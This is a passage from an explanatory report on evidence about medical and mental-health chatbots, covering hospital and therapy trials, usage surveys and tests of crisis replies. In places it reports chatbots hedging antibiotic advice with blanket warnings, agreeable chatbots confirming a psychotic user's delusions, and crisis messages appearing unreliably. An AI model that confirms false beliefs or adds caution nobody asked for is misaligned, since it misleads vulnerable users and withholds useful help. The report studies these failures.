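The changes match what the chatbot told people. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to AI companies' fear of lawsuits, since a company risks more by recommending a drug than by recommending a test. Another possible explanation is that the model learned its caution from medical guidelines, which also discourage unnecessary antibiotics.

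It is unclear whether patients were better off. Prescribing fewer antibiotics would be an improvement if doctors had been prescribing too many, but it would harm any patients who needed them. Total spending didn't change, because lower spending on drugs offset the extra tests. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant, and some patients may have sought care elsewhere or stayed home. Patients with access were also less satisfied with their visits, though their doctors found them easier to communicate with.

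The researchers didn't judge whether each decision was correct, so this experiment neither confirms nor overturns the Oxford result. But chatbots did influence the treatment people received in this hospital, even with a doctor making the final decision. That rules out one reading of the Oxford trial, that chatbots make little difference because people don't act on what they read. The size of the effect may be specific to a hospital like this one, where nearly nine in ten visits ended with a prescription.

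Google has also tried a chatbot called AMIE with patients at a US clinic before their primary care visits. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Even with no such stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Many of the 20 patients interviewed described AMIE as empathetic and easy to understand, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), but some worried about privacy and how it would handle complex problems. The study had no comparison group, and few people who ask a chatbot about symptoms at home have a doctor watching.

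### Trust in wrong answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants rated replies from doctors and from AI. Trustworthiness scores averaged 3.85 for the doctors' replies, 4.26 for accurate AI replies and 4.06 for low-accuracy AI replies. Participants trusted the accurate AI replies significantly more than the doctors' replies, and the low-accuracy ones about as much as the doctors'. Their ratings of how complete and satisfactory the replies were followed the same pattern.

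A much smaller comparison, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), suggests why. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in quality and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and least harmful, while the lay people liked all three about equally. The lay people also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten people with an average age of about 25 are too few to represent patients in general, but the result is consistent with Google's study, in which patients' and clinicians' ratings were not correlated.

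Similarly, participants in the Oxford trial who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. They had been worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care, but they never learned their scores.

People don't always defer to AI, though. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. People who are wary of AI in general could well still miss the mistakes in a particular reply.

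The review also notes that this evidence rests largely on people's stated intentions, which can differ from what they do. In the Chinese hospital, Chen and colleagues found that patients offered the chatbot said they were less inclined to follow their doctors' advice, and the doctors also reported lower compliance. But the hospital's records showed no material change in how often patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

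## The evidence on chatbots for mental health

About 43 million Americans (16% of adults) used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing. KFF asked them about five particular uses:

| What they used AI for | All adults | Adults (millions) | Of those who used AI for mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms or general information about a condition | 11% | 30 | 69% |
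| Advice or coping skills | 11% | 30 | 69% |
| Understanding and comparing treatments | 10% | 27 | 63% |
| Talking through personal concerns, as with a companion | 9% | 24 | 56% |
| Deciding whether to seek professional care | 7% | 19 | 44% |

The last column uses rounded percentages, so each figure could be up to about 5 points off, on top of a sampling error of up to 8 points. The figures for all adults add up to 48%, so users had done an average of three of the five things.

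Looking up a symptom and confiding in a chatbot should be treated as separate activities. Someone who asks what a panic attack feels like wants a fact, and a psychiatrist could check whether the answer is right. Talking to a chatbot every night about a failing marriage could do harm even if the chatbot gives no false information, for example if the person stops calling friends or the chatbot keeps agreeing that everyone is against them. These conversations could also help the person without providing any information.

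A person looking up a symptom would otherwise read a website, while a person confiding in a chatbot might otherwise talk to a friend, a therapist or nobody. Researchers can learn something about symptom lookups by testing chatbots on written cases, but to study confiding they have to follow people for weeks.

### Follow-up, satisfaction and trust

Of the people who used AI for mental health, 42% told KFF they later followed up with a mental health professional. The other 58% make up about 9% of all adults, or 25 million people. Some had no need to follow up. For example, a student who wants a breathing exercise before an exam doesn't need a psychiatrist. KFF didn't report how many wanted professional help and couldn't get it.

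Young users were much less likely than older ones to follow up with a professional about physical health, but not about mental health. KFF found that 16% of adults under 30 had used AI for mental health without seeing a professional afterwards. That is 57% of the young adults who had used it for mental health, almost the same as the share among users of all ages. Many young adults are in this position because so many of them ask AI about mental health.

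Slightly fewer users were at least somewhat satisfied with AI for mental health than for physical health (85% compared with 92%), but more were very satisfied (27% compared with 19%). That 8-point difference is about as large as its margin of error. Satisfaction is somewhat better evidence of a chatbot's usefulness for mental health than for interpreting a lab result, because people can judge well whether a conversation calmed them down. They are less able to judge whether they will feel better in a month, or whether calling a relative would have helped more.

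Sixty-two percent of adults who had used AI for mental health information trusted it at least a fair amount for that purpose, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. As with physical health, the gap doesn't show that using AI builds trust.

### Why other surveys differ

The highest figure comes from a survey for George Mason University. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of adults said they use chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. The share was 80% among those aged 25 to 34.

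Part of the gap with KFF's 16% is probably due to wording. "Managing stress" is a loose phrase, and someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a hectic week could say yes to it. But about 15% of George Mason's respondents said they used chatbots for these purposes every day, while only 7% of adults told KFF in May that they used AI every day for any health purpose. George Mason University's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* (2025) reports that 507 people answered between 5 and 8 December and describes the sample as nationally representative. The margin of error for the 15% is 3 or 4 points, so chance can't explain a figure twice as high as KFF's. The sample very likely contained too many heavy users of AI.

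In the West Health-Gallup survey, 24% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days explored mental health or emotional concerns. If those users are about 40% of adults, as Gallup's list of topics implies, then about 10% of adults asked AI about mental health in a month. That fits well with KFF's figure of 16% over a year.

A British survey found a higher figure because it asked about companionship as well as health. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI in the past year for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 4% did so daily. Most had used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used one designed for companionship.

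Surveys of young people usually cover seeking advice when they feel bad, but not looking up a condition for other reasons. The research institute RAND found that about 13% of adolescents and young adults used chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed in early 2025, and 19% in November, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the difference is around 4 points, so the rise is probably real.

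RAND's 19% is lower than KFF's 28% for adults under 30, but the two groups hardly overlap. The November survey covered ages 12 to 21, according to an unsigned PureSource News article, which also reports that about 63% of the young users had told nobody they were asking a chatbot for this kind of advice.

The public is skeptical. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report these results from Pew's June survey:

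| Effect of chatbots on people who use them for support | Loneliness | Depression | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hurt | 39% | 36% | 29% |
| Mostly help | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Not sure | 27% | 33% | 31% |

Adults under 30 use chatbots for mental health the most, yet 49% of them said chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Older adults were less sure but no more optimistic. Young adults may know more about the harm or have read more about the lawsuits over suicides and delusions. These are opinions about other people, so someone who finds a chatbot helpful can consistently believe it is bad for most lonely users.

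### Trials of chatbots built for therapy

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on examples of good therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, all of whom had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted people to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

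Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people using the chatbot, Therabot, but people on the waiting list also improved. Both groups completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it, according to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research. More than 40% of the improvement with Therabot would probably have happened without it.

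The remaining 3.5 points are still worthwhile, slightly above the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest change a patient would care about. Seven of the 210 people dropped out over eight weeks, which is unusually few for an app trial.

However, a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing and may put off looking for other help while they expect the app soon. A psychologist makes this objection in a letter in MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, and adds that Therabot's developer ran the trial. Heinz and colleagues also call for a comparison with an active treatment. Dartmouth's claim that the results match those of outpatient therapy relies on other studies, because nobody in this one saw a therapist as part of the experiment.

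*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports a newer trial that did include human therapy. The trial randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list, for 12 weeks in 2025. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting list.

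Those two numbers are almost identical, so group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Kai's advantage over it is therefore weak evidence of how Kai compares with good therapy. Kai also reduced depression by about 2 points more than the waiting list did, but no more than group therapy did, and it had no effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, about 35% of each group was missing at the three-month follow-up. Students rated their own symptoms. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to HCPLive. The result may still be right, but the people with the most to gain from these products have run much of the research on them.

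*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools earlier trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Such reviews measure effects with Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across ten studies, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40. Across eight, they had almost no effect on anxiety (0.03), so Kai's benefit for anxiety may be real but isn't typical.

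Without a comparison group, even a large improvement is hard to interpret. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 US adults with at least moderate symptoms who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, about twice the average effect in the pooled trials. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many then recover by themselves, as people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial did. Despite the large average improvement, the researchers classed 57% of participants as not responding.

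### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

KFF's respondents mostly used products like ChatGPT, which researchers have tested less often. The most direct test, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), is small. It randomly divided 147 adults into three groups. Three times a week for three weeks, one group talked to ChatGPT, running mostly on GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them, and another used ChatMind, a therapy chatbot. The third group used neither.

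| Change compared with no chatbot | ChatGPT | ChatMind |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −2.5 points (d = 0.44) | −2.7 points (d = 0.47) |
| Depression (second scale) | d = 0.12, not significant | d = 0.25, not significant |
| Anxiety | d = 0.27, not significant | d = 0.37, not significant |
| Wellbeing | d = 0.20, not significant | d = 0.12, not significant |

All eight differences favor the chatbots. But the ChatGPT result for depression (P = 0.02) came from an exploratory analysis, and correcting for the four outcomes would raise the P value to 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The difference is also smaller than 3.3 points, the smallest change patients would notice.

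Kuta and colleagues say in their text that 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, a loss of 37%, but their participant table lists 76 dropouts, or 52%. Either rate could bias the results, because people who found the conversations useless may have been the most likely to leave. Some participants also came from a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and most liked the idea of AI therapy from the start.

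Two much larger British trials were less encouraging. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey, and 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

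Discussing problems rather than hobbies with the chatbot made no lasting difference to how people felt. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed problems felt slightly worse, by 0.09 on the study's wellbeing scale. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, well within the margin of error. Following the advice was associated with better wellbeing, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who follow suggestions were already improving.

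Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers made the model friendlier for some people and colder for others by adjusting its internal activations. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics.

The friendlier model made people feel better during conversations, though this effect shrank over the weeks, and it had no effect on their depression, anxiety or general wellbeing after a month. The 95% range, from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, rules out all but a tiny effect. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one conversation that month, the emotional group was no different and the political group was a little better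 off. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the emotional or political study, but the pattern suggests that emotional conversations more likely failed to help than did harm.

Participants also became more attached. About 23% grew to want the conversations more while liking them less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly model instead of a cold one, one more develops this pattern. The pattern is a warning sign rather than an addiction, and the study followed participants for no more than a month.

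These results don't really contradict the small benefit that Kuta and colleagues found. Nearly everyone in the British trials talked to a chatbot, so the main comparisons would not show an effect that comes from talking to a chatbot regardless of the topic. Few participants were seeking treatment either, and people who aren't depressed have little room to improve on measures of depression.

Texting another person seems to reduce loneliness more than texting a chatbot. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, had 296 first-semester university students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot that followed advice from relationship science, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or keeping a short journal. Only texting the other student significantly reduced loneliness, according to 404 Media.

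In a four-week trial of ChatGPT by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, participants became less lonely on average, but those who spent the most time chatting were more dependent on the chatbot and socialized less. The trial is often cited as evidence that ChatGPT makes people lonelier, but *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* notes that it had no group without ChatGPT. The researchers also didn't control how long people chatted beyond a daily minimum, so people may have chatted more because they were lonely. A commentary, *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, concludes that the trial doesn't establish harm.

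### Whether Therabot's results apply to ChatGPT

The Therabot result is weak evidence about what KFF's respondents were using. Therabot's developers trained it for therapy, its app prompted people every day, and its users had a diagnosis and spent an average of about six hours with it. Someone who asks ChatGPT about insomnia twice in a year is not receiving the same treatment, and may not be receiving treatment at all. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot support among people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, also notes that people use digital mental health programs far less in ordinary life than in trials.

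Staff also monitored Therabot, intervening 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one giving medical advice. Participants sent roughly 26,000 messages, so replies that needed correcting were rare, at about one for every 2,000 messages. But with 106 people in the group, staff intervened for either reason about once for every four users. People using ChatGPT at home don't have staff monitoring their conversations this way. Dartmouth quotes Michael Heinz, the study's first author, saying that no generative AI is ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

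The comparison of ChatGPT with ChatMind is far too small to show that special training makes no difference. The difference in depression was 0.03 standard deviations, but the 95% range runs from 0.46 in ChatMind's favor to 0.39 in ChatGPT's, so either could be clearly better. Newer general-purpose models may well be better therapists than GPT-4o, and they may also be better at keeping people talking, but neither can be inferred from tests of their medical knowledge.

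### Replies to people in crisis

An average over a few hundred volunteers can hide a disastrous reply to one suicidal person, so researchers also test crisis replies directly. The Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health on written cases that covered asthma and diabetes and also included seven patients with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health answered each case 32 times, half the time with lab results and vital signs added. The researchers recorded whether it displayed its separate crisis message.

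The message appeared in 41 of 224 replies (18%) and was no more common when the danger was greater. It appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) when the patient had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient didn't. All 16 of the higher-risk replies with the message came from a single case, and the message never appeared when lab results were added to that case. Lab results don't make a suicidal person safer, so something other than the risk was evidently triggering the message.

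Even when ChatGPT Health failed to show a message about where to get help that night, it could still tell people to see a doctor soon. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* included two psychiatric cases with a single correct level of urgency, one about passive suicidal thoughts and the other about a first psychotic episode. In those cases, the chatbot chose the right level in 52 of 64 replies and advised too little urgency only once.

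Recognizing psychosis from a list of symptoms is also easier than answering someone who is psychotic. A man who believes his neighbors are broadcasting his thoughts may ask how to block the signal, without describing the belief as a symptom. A good reply takes his fear seriously without confirming the belief, but a chatbot trained to be agreeable may confirm it anyway, especially after hours of conversation.

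In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, an updated GPT-5 gave replies that met its standards in 92% of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. For suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the updated model's failure rates of 8% and 9% don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI also set the standards and used automated grading.

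In the Mount Sinai test, three months after that improvement, the crisis message was still unreliable, though the test used a different product with a smaller model. OpenAI has since released several newer models, but in the 2026 test of 15 chatbots, newer ones still underestimated the urgency of some psychiatric emergencies. Current chatbots probably handle an explicit statement of suicidal intent much better than those of 2024 did. It is less clear how they handle a hint of suicidal intent, or a long conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality.

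### How often these conversations happen

OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week worldwide.

The estimates depend on software that looks for rare events among a vast number of harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the estimate for psychosis. It must also miss people who hide what they are planning. The true numbers could be well above or below OpenAI's.

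The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal or psychotic. Any group of hundreds of millions of people will include many who are already in crisis, and some of them will tell a chatbot. The estimates do show that people routinely have these conversations with ChatGPT, so even a small failure rate would affect many people. If 9% of the replies to those 1.2 million people were inadequate, as in OpenAI's harder test, more than 100,000 people a week would get an inadequate reply.

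### AI use and depression

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an internet survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025. MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* reports that people who used AI daily for personal reasons were more likely than non-users to have at least moderate symptoms of depression, and reported more anxiety and irritability. The respondents weren't a random sample, which matters less for a link like this than for an estimate of how many people use AI.

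The survey measured each person only once, so it can't show whether depression or chatbot use came first. Depressed people may turn to a chatbot because they want company when they can't sleep, feel they have worn out their friends, or want to know whether what they feel is depression. If so, daily users would be more depressed than non-users even if chatbots had no effect on mood or slightly improved it.

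Particle.news' *Study Links Frequent Personal Use of AI Chatbots to Higher Self-Reported Depression* reports that the researchers found no such link for use at work or school. That makes it unlikely that spending time with AI is depressing in itself, though the lack of a link could be partly because people with jobs tend to be healthier. The finding also doesn't settle whether personal conversations with AI make people depressed or depressed people seek them out.

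A study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year found that people who reported more chatbot use tended to be lonelier later, and that lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later. Both effects were small and similar in size, 404 Media reports. Repeated surveys give better evidence than a single one, but a divorce or a move to a new city between two surveys could still increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

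Depression and anxiety also rise and fall on their own, which makes a chatbot's effects harder to identify. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6% to 8% of participants had clearly worse depression or anxiety two or three weeks later, whether they had discussed their problems or their hobbies. If the same were true of the 43 million Americans who use AI for mental health, around 3 million would get worse within weeks of a given conversation for reasons unrelated to it.

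### People who have no therapist

Many people who might use a chatbot are unlikely to see a therapist instead. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 58% of people with clinical-level mental health problems seek no professional help, and that waits for treatment average more than three months. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

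The trials are more relevant to this group than they first appear, because almost three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric care. Compared with no treatment, a chatbot seems to reduce depression by 2 to 4 points out of 27 over a few weeks. There is reasonable evidence of this for programs like Therabot but little for ChatGPT. Someone with mild depression who uses ChatGPT to plan the week, practice a coping technique or work out what to tell a doctor is unlikely to be harmed. They will probably benefit a little, though texting a friend would probably help more.

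Trials of this size can't detect serious harm when it is rare. Even if none of the 2,300 participants came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 770. Among 43 million users, that would be about 56,000 people. The British trial of personal advice also filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them, and it wasn't designed for people in crisis.

The balance of benefit and risk therefore looks much worse for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. None of these trials shows that a general-purpose chatbot helps such a person, and the tests of crisis replies show that safeguards can fail unpredictably. Someone who confides only in a chatbot may also have nobody to correct a bad reply or to notice warning signs that a therapist might catch, such as when a person stops sleeping or starts giving things away.

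The effect of chatbots on mental health also depends heavily on whether they lead people to human help or keep them from it. A chatbot that persuades one in ten frightened users to call a doctor could do more good that way than through the support it offers itself. A chatbot could also do harm, even if every user reports being satisfied, by making distress bearable enough that people put off treatment. In their review of everyday chatbot use, Wei, Xie and colleagues found no study that had measured whether people went on to seek help. KFF's poll comes closer than most, but its 42% figure covers everyone who used AI for mental health, and KFF didn't publish a separate figure for the 19 million adults who asked AI whether they needed professional care.
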